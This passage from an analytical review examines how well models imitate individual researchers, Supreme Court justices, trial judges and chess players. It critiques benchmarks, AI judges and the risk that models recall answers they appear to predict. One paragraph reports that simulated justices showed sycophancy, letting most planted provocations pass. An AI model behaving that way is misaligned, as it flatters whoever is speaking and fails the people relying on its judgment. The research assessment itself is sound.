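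| What the model saw besides the background | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by another researcher | 2.94 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| Nothing | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| The author's papers on earlier topics | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| The author's other papers on the same topic | 3.44 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.72 |
| The real paper's motivation and core idea | 3.63 | 3.83 | 3.86 | 3.99 |

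Four models scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher when given the author's earlier papers than when given another researcher's. Gu and colleagues conclude that models can reproduce behaviour specific to an individual. But all four did slightly better with no papers than with the author's, and the author's earlier papers did not raise the similarity score of any of the 19 models Gu and colleagues tested. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the harm done by irrelevant papers. Salewski and colleagues' comparison of matching and mismatched expert personas left the same doubt about whether the match helped or the mismatch did harm.

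The other researcher's papers were also chosen at random, so they probably covered more distant topics. A fairer control would use someone who works on similar topics. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) used such a control for a different task, predicting which works a researcher's next paper would cite. It ranked 2.33 million candidates using only the researcher's past publications, and counted only works the researcher had never cited. Ranking quality was 6.3 to 6.9 times as high with the researcher's own record as with the records of people who had published on similar topics.

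So a publication record does contain something particular to the person, but it predicted what they read, and only roughly. The main methods placed at least one correct work among their first 100 suggestions for 30% to 37% of papers. Researchers could also stay on the same topic from one paper to the next, which Gu and colleagues did not allow.

### Scores for consistency with the author

Gu and colleagues also wanted to give credit to an answer that differs from the real paper but reflects the author's way of thinking. They scored five kinds of consistency:

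- *Foundational premise*: framing problems as the author does, for example by tracing them to noise in the data.
- *Strategic preference*: making the same trade-offs, such as favouring general theory over practical applications.
- *Logic mapping*: arguing in the same pattern, such as turning a complex problem into formal symbols.
- *Keyword style*: using the author's preferred terms, such as "feature manifold" instead of "embedding space".
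- *Taboo avoidance*: staying away from methods the author has criticised.

Keyword style is part of an author's voice. Some premises and taboos are too, since a researcher may have repeated the same objection in every paper for ten years.

Giving the four models the author's earlier papers, rather than nothing, changed each model's average across the five scores by 0 to 0.05 points. The clearest gain was in taboo avoidance, where Qwen-3 rose from 3.62 to 3.83. This is weak evidence that the models picked up what an author disapproves of.

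The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-5.1 scored 4.16 for sharing the author's premises without being given any of the author's papers, while Llama 3.1 scored 3.77 even when given the real paper's core idea. A 3 means that any researcher in the field could have written the answer, and a 4 means that it captures the author's core way of thinking. GPT-5.1 can't have learned that way of thinking from a prompt that contained nothing else by the author. Either the judge rewarded good research proposals in general, or GPT-5.1 had been trained on some of these papers. The second is likely because at least one of the papers dates from 2014.

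### What human raters saw

Three doctoral students also rated answers from two models, using one test paper for each of the 100 researchers.

| Rating | Qwen-3 235B, earlier topics | Qwen-3 235B, same topic | GPT-5.1, earlier topics | GPT-5.1, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the author's thinking | 11% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of past work | 58% | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Failed attempt at the author's thinking | 31% | 60% | 38% | 67% |
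| Successful transfer of thinking | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The raters' agreement was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few successes, the difference between 0% and 4% means little, but the raters clearly thought success was rare. Gu and colleagues report no ratings of the authors' real solutions, so we can't tell how often the raters would have recognised a researcher's thinking in the researcher's own work.

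One example shows what the raters meant by simple imitation. The real paper examined whether a language model can teach a weaker one by explaining its reasoning. The teacher predicts where the student will go wrong and uses a limited number of explanations where they will help most. Qwen-3 had seen two older papers by the same first author, one about sentences containing "and", "or" and "but", and one about marking short student answers automatically. It proposed building on the first paper's dataset, reusing that paper's training method and adding word-level features from the second, but its proposal didn't address when an explanation is worth giving.

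Gu and colleagues call this kind of copying lazy, but their prompt encouraged the model to borrow methods from the older papers. They told the model that it was a brilliant researcher and gave it the papers as "inspiration". They didn't mention that the papers shared an author or ask the model to think like that person.

In another example, the background described the slang, misspellings and brevity of social media posts. The real paper reported on a competition in which 46 teams classified the sentiment of such posts. GPT-5.1 instead designed a classifier, using the author's earlier idea of getting free training data from the web. The background didn't indicate whether the author would build a classifier or run a competition, and the author could plausibly have written GPT-5.1's plan in another year.

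A plan that differs from the scientist's real one can therefore be just as good, or just as typical of that scientist. Unlike the surveys that repeated their questions, this study can't show how well a perfect copy could do, because a scientist usually solves a problem and writes it up only once.

### Copying more words and fewer ideas

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller models on researchers' earlier papers. They measured how much the answers copied the researchers' wording with ROUGE, a set of scores for the overlap between two texts. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words.

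Overlap can be measured as recall (*R*), the share of the real text's words that appear in the answer, or precision (*P*), the share of the answer's words that appear in the real text. The usual combined score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If both texts have 200 words and share 46, recall, precision and the combined score are all 23%. An answer of 2,000 words that includes 150 of the 200 has a recall of 75% but a precision of only 7.5%, so its combined score is 13.6%. Gu and colleagues describe ROUGE as a measure of recall, but GPT-5.1, which wrote a very long answer in their published example, scored under 10, so their version presumably penalises length as well.

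The table shows the results for Qwen-3 8B.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | Similarity to real paper | Premise | Strategy | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no other papers | 23.1 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| One model trained on all authors | 27.2 | 2.99 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| A separate model for each author | 23.4 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.49 |
| Prompting based on cognitive theory | 20.9 | 3.64 | 4.01 | 4.18 | 3.97 |

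Training one model on all the scientists together raised the word overlap and lowered every other score in the table. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with ROUGE-1 rising from 22.1 to 28.0 and the premise score falling from 3.03 to 2.81. Each training example began with a profile of its author, so the model could in principle have learned to distinguish between them. Gu and colleagues think that training on many people at once averaged out what was distinctive about each.

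Averaging could explain why this training taught the model nothing about individuals, but not why the scores fell below those of the untrained model, which had no information about them either. Similarity to the real papers also fell to 2.99, lower than when Qwen-3 was given another researcher's papers (3.19). The model seems to have lost some of its general ability to plan research.

Length may also have affected the results. The real approach and solution passages together averaged just under 200 tokens, so training on them probably taught the model to write shorter answers. These would score higher on ROUGE and give the judge less detail to compare with the author's habits.

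Training a separate model for each researcher changed almost nothing. Gu and colleagues think this suggests that training captures surface patterns rather than ways of thinking. A simpler explanation is that the models had too little training data. The researchers being imitated had an average of 18.8 papers each, including those reserved for the test, whereas the successful imitations of novelists used an author's complete works.

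The prompting method did best. A model first drafted an answer using a description of the author's personality. It then searched the author's earlier papers for missing details and rewrote the draft. Finally, it rewrote the draft again to fit a profile of the author's premises, strategy, logic, keywords and taboos. The judge scored answers on those same five traits, so much of the improvement in those scores is circular.

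The rise in similarity from 3.41 to 3.64 is better evidence, because the judge based that score only on comparing the answer with the real paper. But Llama 3.1 gained just 0.02 points from the same method, and several rounds of revision might improve an answer regardless of whose profile the model used. Repeating the procedure with another researcher's profile would test this, but Gu and colleagues don't report doing so.

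### What a published paper leaves out

The test relies on introductions as evidence of how researchers think. Scientists have long doubted that papers show this. In 1963 the immunologist Peter Medawar argued on BBC radio that the scientific paper is a fraud. Tregoning (2026) explains in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* that Medawar meant the format misrepresents how scientists work, not that they invent their data.

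Some of the difference between a scientific paper and the thinking behind it is deliberate. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* quotes the psychologist Daryl Bem's advice that an article should be "a short story with a single linear narrative line". According to *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories*, authors also change the order of events and tidy up their reasons for doing an experiment. *From ideas to studies* suggests looking for scientists' real thinking in memoirs and farewell lectures instead.

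Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstructed eight research projects from what the researchers themselves had written or confirmed. In one, the researchers wanted to turn tables into readable text after training a model on only a few hundred examples. They began with an existing kind of network that could copy words from a table. It copied the values reasonably well but wrote ungrammatical sentences around them. The researchers concluded that copying is easy to learn from a few examples but language is not. They then looked for a model that could already write fluently and found GPT-2, which had just appeared.

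The researchers made the decisive step when they reread the paper that described their original network. They realised that the network switched between a language model and a copying mechanism, so they could replace the language model with GPT-2 and keep the copying mechanism. A model given only a description of the final system would learn what they built, but not about the failed attempt that prompted their search or the rereading that showed them how the parts fitted together.

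A more basic problem with the test is that Gu and colleagues gave each model the background and compared its first answer with the author's final one. In the table project, a perfect copy of the researchers on their first day would have proposed the original network, and the judge would have marked it down for differing from the published paper. To predict the final system, a model would have had to predict the results of experiments it had no chance to run.

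Researchers' own accounts of their work are imperfect too. Li and Chen point out that code versions and experiment logs can confirm the order of events, but no similar record can confirm the reasons people remember.

Pandey and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked authors which earlier works had shaped or inspired their papers. For the 313 papers with complete reference lists, authors named 839 such works but had not cited 89 of them. Where the citing text was available, authors described building on the named work in only about 7.6% of cases, according to a classifier that made many mistakes.

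A finished paper rarely lists the ideas its author considered and rejected. But rankings and journal acceptances record both what people chose and what they rejected, which is one reason some researchers have trained models on them.

### Relying on AI judges

Apart from the three students' ratings, an AI model scored all the ideas and ways of thinking. Li and Chen give two reasons to be cautious about such scores. They showed an AI judge 26 pairs of research ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up literature did not prevent this. Li and Chen also describe a project that used clinicians' notes to simulate therapy patients. AI judges rated plain GPT-4 as a more faithful patient than these simulations, while mental health experts ranked them the other way round.

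Judges can also disagree about the same text. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, asked four models which of two answers sounded more like a particular expert. Two preferred answers based on a model's stereotype of the expert to answers based on the expert's public work, and the other two found no difference. GPT-5-nano's scores for the 100 researchers may be right, but differences of a tenth of a point from a single small judge are weak evidence.

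### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the benchmark or a detailed reply to it. The models that Gu and colleagues tested are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably score higher, but they might not be better at copying a particular scientist. In the original results, GPT-5.1's proposals were closer to the real papers than the other three models' in the table, but giving the model the author's earlier work did not bring its proposals any closer.

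The closest later experiment is by Kassis, who works for the company that develops mimeo, a tool that compiles a named expert's public work into a file for an AI agent. The agent answered all 20 questions about obscure statements by four experts when it had the file, but at most ten without any sources. AI judges could often tell which expert's file the agent was using from its replies to short, open questions, but they did barely better than guessing on engineering tasks.

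Kassis then tested judgment with 16 new situations in which the agent had to apply an expert's principles. The agent gave the expected recommendation at least 94% of the time with the file, and did equally well without it. A good model would have given the expected answers anyway, so the test could not show whether the file had any effect. Kassis proposes testing the agent on decisions where the expert's documented view differs from the model's usual answer, and having people who know the expert's work judge the results.

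Developers are already using simulated researchers. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a system that gives GPT-5.1 the abstracts of a researcher's papers so that a possible collaborator can rehearse a first conversation. The model is instructed to rely only on those publications and to acknowledge when a topic falls outside them. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes the unfamiliar problems on which someone would most want the researcher's judgment.

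## Simulated judges

Judges publish both their votes and their reasons, so researchers can compare a simulated judge's voice and decisions separately with those of the real judge. The US Supreme Court is especially convenient because its nine justices hear the same cases, question the lawyers in public, and put their names to their opinions and votes.

### Questions at oral argument

Before the justices decide a case, they question each side's lawyers at a hearing called oral argument. Lawyers who can afford it rehearse in a moot court, sometimes with former judges playing the justices. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could play the justices.

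The researchers used transcripts of 62 cases from the first half of 2024. A model received the facts, the legal question, the hearing so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to write that justice's remark. They gave five models three prompts. The simplest only named the justice to play. Another added a profile of the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning, and the last also told the model to act as a moot court judge and challenge logical errors. Three of the models also ran as agents that could search the case files and look up a justice's past votes before responding.

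To measure realism, people compared pairs of remarks and chose the more realistic one. With ties counted as half a win, the best simulator, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 55.6% of its comparisons, while the justices' real remarks won only 41.1% of theirs. Zhang and colleagues point out that justices sometimes make procedural remarks, whereas the prompts told the models to probe the lawyer's argument. None of the raters had argued before an appeals court, so they may also have chosen whatever matched their idea of a justice. Experts on Dennett also preferred the model's answer about robots to his own.

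The researchers also inserted provocations into the lawyers' speeches. A lawyer might be rude to the court, make political remarks that clashed with the justice's known views, or start arguing for the other side. The models challenged fewer than 40% of the breaches of decorum and fewer than 10% of the other provocations, although a real justice would be unlikely to let a lawyer switch sides without comment. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whoever is talking to it.

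The researchers measured usefulness by checking whether the simulated questions raised the legal issues from the real hearing. Each simulator responded to a lawyer's opening statement three times as each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators at least partly covered more than 60% of the issues, but the best covered only 41% in full. The models also concentrated on one or two types of question and almost never joked or spoke to another justice. The best model caught more than 80% of the planted errors for seven of ten kinds of faulty reasoning, but all did poorly on misleading numbers and samples.

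These results are better evidence of whether a lawyer would be well prepared than of whether the simulated Justice Alito's questions matched what Alito would ask. The evidence on individual justices is limited. Adding a justice's profile to the prompt made no noticeable difference to the tone of the questions. But GPT-4o produced more neutral questions when simulating Chief Justice Roberts than when simulating Alito, which fits earlier research on the two men.

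A justice's questions contain clues to their vote, but Zhang and colleagues did not test votes. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) describes statistical models fitted separately to each justice's questions. Using only the number, tone and wording of those questions, the models correctly predicted 73% of the justices' votes between the 1998 and 2015 terms. Running simulated questions through such a model would show whether they predict the justice's actual vote. A simulator that attacks every lawyer in the same way would probably fail this test.

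### Predicting answers from a legal philosophy

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tried to predict justices' decisions from their earlier opinions. With a law professor's help, they wrote fourteen questions about legal philosophy, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and whether the meaning of the constitution is fixed. A language model read a justice's past opinions and marked which side the justice took in each one. The researchers averaged the marks into a profile of the justice.

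They tested the profiles on 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. A model received the facts, a yes-or-no legal question and the unnamed profile of the judge who wrote one of the opinions, then predicted that judge's answer. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models.

| What the model received | Majority authors | Dissenters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
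| Facts and profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The 50% score without a profile follows from the design. The two authors always disagreed, and a model given only the facts has no information about which one it is predicting, so it gives the same answer for both and is right about one.

The profile therefore added 11.7 percentage points, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. An average of 61.7% means that the models got both authors right more often than they got both wrong, and the difference was about 23% of all cases. The profiles clearly contained some information about the individual justices, but the models were still wrong about dissenters more than half the time.

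One of the fourteen questions asked whether the law should favour limited or active government, which is close to asking about party politics. Removing it from a version of the profile that gave more weight to recent opinions only reduced the gain from 11.9 points to 10.1. But several other questions, such as those on equality and minority rights, also divide American conservatives from liberals, so the models may have been predicting from politics as much as from legal philosophy. The models do need some information about the individual. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models told only to act as a Supreme Court judge all voted to the left of Roberts.

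### Rulings the models may remember

When given no profile, the models gave the Court's actual answer in 90.9% of cases. Always choosing the more common answer would have been correct in 57.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly reproducing memorized rulings.

Older statistical forecasts support that conclusion. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) presents a method that used only information available before each decision. Across 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013, it predicted 69.7% of the Court's decisions and 70.9% of individual votes. It would be surprising if language models using only such information could forecast 90.9% of rulings in a set that excluded unanimous cases.

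A model that has memorized a ruling may also have memorized who dissented. Withholding the justice's name makes the vote harder to recall, but a profile could still identify the justice, a risk Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Testing the profiles on cases decided after the models' training ended would remove most of the doubt about whether the models are recalling votes.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an example of a model recalling an outcome it appeared to predict. The model predicted the result of a federal appeal with complete confidence and was right, but every claim in its explanation described the ruling, and one gave the date. Legal cases leaked less on average than the other prediction tasks in that study, and *TEMPO* (2026) puts leakage in legal prediction at 0.1% to 4.0%. Still, a model could use a remembered ruling without mentioning it in its explanation,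 and Supreme Court rulings are far more widely discussed than ordinary appeals.

A case description written after the decision can also contain clues to the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that models beat a human benchmark on UK employment tribunal cases, but that this was not evidence of better legal reasoning, because the models had exploited such clues.

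Even a genuine prediction doesn't require legal reasoning. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) describes a program that correctly predicted 83% of votes without using any information about what the case was about. It used only the other justices' votes in the case and who usually voted with whom. The program couldn't forecast decisions, because the other votes become public only with the decision. Its score also can't be compared with the profiles' 61.7%, because its test included unanimous cases, which are easy to predict, and half the profile test consisted of dissents.

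### The Judge AI experiment

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by inventing a case and giving it to both judges and a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

Spamann and Klöhn adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general who had supported an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether a defendant is guilty of aiding crimes only if he specifically directed his help towards them. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission. In another, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each participant also received one of two real precedents, which supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it.

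GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic one's. Precedent had no significant effect on their decisions, and they upheld convictions somewhat more often when precedent favored reversing them. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when precedent supported doing so and 76% when it didn't. The defendant's character had no significant effect on the decisions of GPT-4o or the students.

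Only about eight judges saw each version, so the strange pattern for the sympathetic defendant, 40% and then 83%, may be partly chance. The judges also had only an hour, and three wrote reasons that contradicted their votes, which Spamann and Klöhn corrected. Each judge decided the case once, so the experiment compares the model with judges as a group and can't show whether the model could copy any one of them.

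Leakage is a smaller worry here. The real appeals court overturned Perišić's conviction, while GPT-4o upheld it in 87 of its 100 decisions, so it wasn't simply repeating the real outcome. The model also failed to identify the study when Posner and Saran showed it the materials and asked for their source.

### Attempts to make the model decide like the judges

Posner and Saran next asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote, rather than to decide the case itself. It predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. If the 25 had voted at the real judges' rates, the numbers would have been 10, 21, 25 and 22, in the order of the table. The model may have relied on how often appeals courts uphold decisions in general. If so, its forecast was a typical answer, like the item mean in the survey studies.

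Other instructions did little better. When the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good conduct but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should weigh the moral and practical consequences of a ruling, it used those consequences to justify the result it had already reached. Yet when asked how five fictional judges with different philosophies would decide the sympathetic defendant's case, it predicted that two would overturn the conviction despite the precedent.

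The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one instruction, which told it to review the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The effect was then about as strong as it had been for the judges. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards matching the judges, but they describe the model as harsher on the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

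One explanation is that a model trained on judicial opinions learns that decisions follow from statutes and precedents, because judges present them that way. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it seems to have influenced their votes. Posner and Saran therefore doubted that fine-tuning on published opinions would help. Developers' later training may also have taught the model to defer to the law, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

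More capable models did not match the judges' decisions more closely. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' rates by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Of the models that Posner and Saran tested, only GPT-4.1 decided more like the judges than like the students.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found the same contrast in a more ordinary case, about which state's law should govern a car accident. A court had put the victim's pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law did not limit them. GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 attempts, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party did not explain the judges' choices. The judges applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in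 46%, which suggests that some wanted the victim to receive full compensation.

The gap may be smaller than it looks from those figures. Half the judges had to apply a flexible standard, under which the court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran think this standard allowed either answer, so a judge who departed from the expected one may have been using legitimate discretion.

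A much larger comparison also found that models were more rigid than people. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 50,000 decisions from three models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the law against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be fair. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do, but still far more rigid than people.

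### Whether the judges or the model decided better

When precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while 60% of the judges overturned it. GPT-4o therefore imitated the judges poorly in these cases, but whether it also decided badly depends on whether a judge should follow precedent even when the defendant is sympathetic.

Legal formalists hold that judges should apply the law as it stands. On this view GPT-4o did better, since two people who committed the same acts should not receive different verdicts because one is more likeable. But its advantage is not absolute even by this standard, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully reject them, and remorse might be some evidence of what the defendant had intended.

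Legal realists answer that no set of rules anticipates every case. Judges who bend a rule when it would produce an unjust or absurd result may be doing their job, and may help keep public confidence in the courts. This defence is stronger for the judges who avoided the limit on damages than for those who favoured a remorseful defendant, because a judge could openly defend the principle of full compensation for a serious injury.

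Posner and Saran lean towards the judges' way of deciding. They argue that GPT-4o decided like the law students, and that hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges may be better than students at most of the job, such as assessing witnesses or managing a trial, and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality.

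Some legal decisions can be checked against a later outcome. Under New York law, judges must decide bail only on the risk that a defendant will flee, and a court can later see who failed to appear. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study in which a statistical model predicted this risk so much better than judges did that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The war crimes appeal has no such outcome, and neither does sentencing, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares models' sentences with the average chosen by 123 retired judges. A model could match that average even if the judges' sentences were wrong.

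A formalist and a realist could therefore agree on how far GPT-4o departed from the judges but disagree about whether to correct the difference. Training it to match them would make it a more faithful copy, but a formalist would say its decisions had become worse. A perfect copy would also, like the judges, have to let sympathy affect its vote and then write an opinion that never mentions that sympathy. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such an AI judge.

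## Chess models trained on human moves

The record of a chess game consists almost entirely of the players' decisions, without their reasons, so a model trained on these records has no prose to imitate. Researchers can measure how closely the model imitates players by its move-matching rate, which is how often it picks the move the player made. They can also measure the quality of its moves using chess programs (engines) such as Stockfish, which play far better than any person and can estimate how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning.

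Chess players memorise opening moves and repeat them for years, much as authors return to favourite themes, so researchers often leave openings out of their tests. After each side has made 15 moves, nearly every position is new, and a model can no longer rely on what the player did in the same position before.

### Predicting players of a given strength

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess models that predict human moves instead of trying to win. Each model learned from players at a different rating, from 1100 to 1900, on the chess site Lichess. Ratings reflect past results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

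Each Maia model was best at predicting the moves of players at its own level. The least accurate pairing, the 1900 model predicting players rated 1100, was right 46% of the time. That equalled the best result from any version of Stockfish or Leela, two engines that play much better chess than Maia. Maia's predictions got worse when it was allowed to look several moves ahead, as strong engines do.

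In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared three generations of these models on 884,049 positions. Maia matched 51.6% of the players' moves. Maia-2, a single model that takes the players' ratings as input, matched 52.0%, and the new Maia-3 matched 57.1%. Part of the improvement came from showing Maia-3 the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

As in the surveys, no model can match every human choice, because people are themselves inconsistent. Stronger players are easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% by those rated 2500 to 2800. *Maia-2* (2024) suggests this is because good moves are more predictable and bad ones more random.

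### Predicting a particular player

Such a model gives the same prediction for everyone with the same rating, much like the item mean in the survey studies. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia separately on each amateur's games in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*. The table shows move-matching rates on held-out games, excluding each side's first five moves.

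| Games the player had played | Closest Maia model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal models were better at predicting both good moves and serious mistakes, and their advantage lasted throughout the game. But fine-tuning on only 1,000 games made the predictions worse.

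Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted a chess model to individual players using only 20 games from each. They first trained the model, Maia-2, to tell apart many players with long records. For each new player, they started from the settings of the most similar of these players and adjusted them to the new player's games. This raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 51.5% to 53.2% with 20 games and to 53.7% with 500.

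Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, trained one system on 47,864 players and represented each player's style with a short list of numbers. The system matched 59.0% of moves with this personal information and 54.4% without it.

Personal data typically adds between two and five percentage points to the accuracy of a model that already predicts a player's move about half the time. Maia-3 improved on Maia-2 by about as much without personal data. These studies used different positions and older generic models, so it isn't clear how much a player's own games would add to Maia-3.

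The gains are smaller for top players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, but the average matching rate rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that this rate is a poor measure of style because it penalises natural variation. When they let the models look ahead, the rate fell to 26.3%, but the overall pattern of moves came closer to the players' own.

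They caution that looking ahead may simply have smoothed out the pattern. The overall pattern, like the spread of answers in a survey, can also look right when most individual choices are wrong, as they were here.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, from their games against outsiders. Each player's own model fitted their moves better than the other seven did. But it raised the probability of the player's actual move by less than 1% in relative terms compared with a generic model of elite play. For example, a probability of 50% would rise to less than 50.5%.

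Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players, which the models had not been trained on. The distances below run from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

| Method | Openings: generic | Openings: personal | Results: generic | Results: personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal input to the model | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.164 | 0.150 |
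| Personal re-ranking of its top five moves | 0.555 | 0.437 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Re-ranking brought the openings much closer to the real ones, although part of that gain may come from the small number of real games. It did not bring the wins, draws and losses any closer. Elite players rehearse their openings more than their other choices, so the method recovered their habits better than their play in unfamiliar positions.

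### Recognising a player from the moves

Personal models identify players far more reliably than they predict players' moves. For each of 400 amateurs, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 of the player's games and named the player whose model matched the most moves. They were right 98% of the time, but only 55% of the time when they used only the moves after each side's fifteenth.

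*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model only to recognise players. Given 100 games by one of 2,844 players, it identified the player 98% of the time, or 86% without the opening moves. A much simpler program that used only a player's first five moves reached 93%, which shows how much openings reveal about a player's identity. Without openings, the main model's success rate was 54% among 41,184 players and 31% among top-ranked players, who were much stronger than the amateurs it had trained on.

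A model can identify someone 98% of the time and still get more than 40% of their moves wrong, because a small advantage adds up over many moves. Suppose 100 games contain 3,500 moves by one player, and the player's own model matches 55% of them while another player's model matches 50%. The player's own model will get about 175 more moves right, whereas chance typically shifts either total by only about 30. So even if a copy is recognisably like a person, that is weak evidence that it will decide the next case as they would.

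### Playing better than everyone in the training data

Maia's developers wanted to reproduce human mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained only to imitate players can play better than all of them. They trained models on written records of Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, and were never given the rules or shown a board.

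An invented example shows how such a model could improve on its sources. Ada, Ben and Cleo have each faced the same three positions many times. Each position has one good move, and each player always goes wrong in a different position. A model learns from an equal number of each player's games.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Model's probability for the good move | Model's most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
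| Position 1 | Mistake | Good | Good | 67% | Good |
| Position 2 | Good | Mistake | Good | 67% | Good |
| Position 3 | Good | Good | Mistake | 67% | Good |

If the model picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it plays the good move 67% of the time, as often as each player. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that has learned the data perfectly and picks moves this way can't have a higher expected score than the best player, provided every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The model gives each move the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs.

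If the model always plays its most probable move, it is right in all three positions, because two of the three players know the good move in each. Developers use a setting called temperature to control how strongly the model favors its most probable move. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the good move is twice as likely as the mistake. At 0.1, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

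The vote can even select a move that no player usually makes. Suppose one player chooses the good move 45% of the time and a particular mistake 55% of the time, and another does the same with a different mistake. Averaged over the two players, the good move has a probability of 45% and each mistake 27.5%.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weaker players, always taking the most probable move raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players often playing reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

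The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since players in that set chose more similar moves in common positions. In their view, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The evidence is thin because there are only three models to compare. A small model playing without a board may also have been unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learned from.

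### When the vote fails

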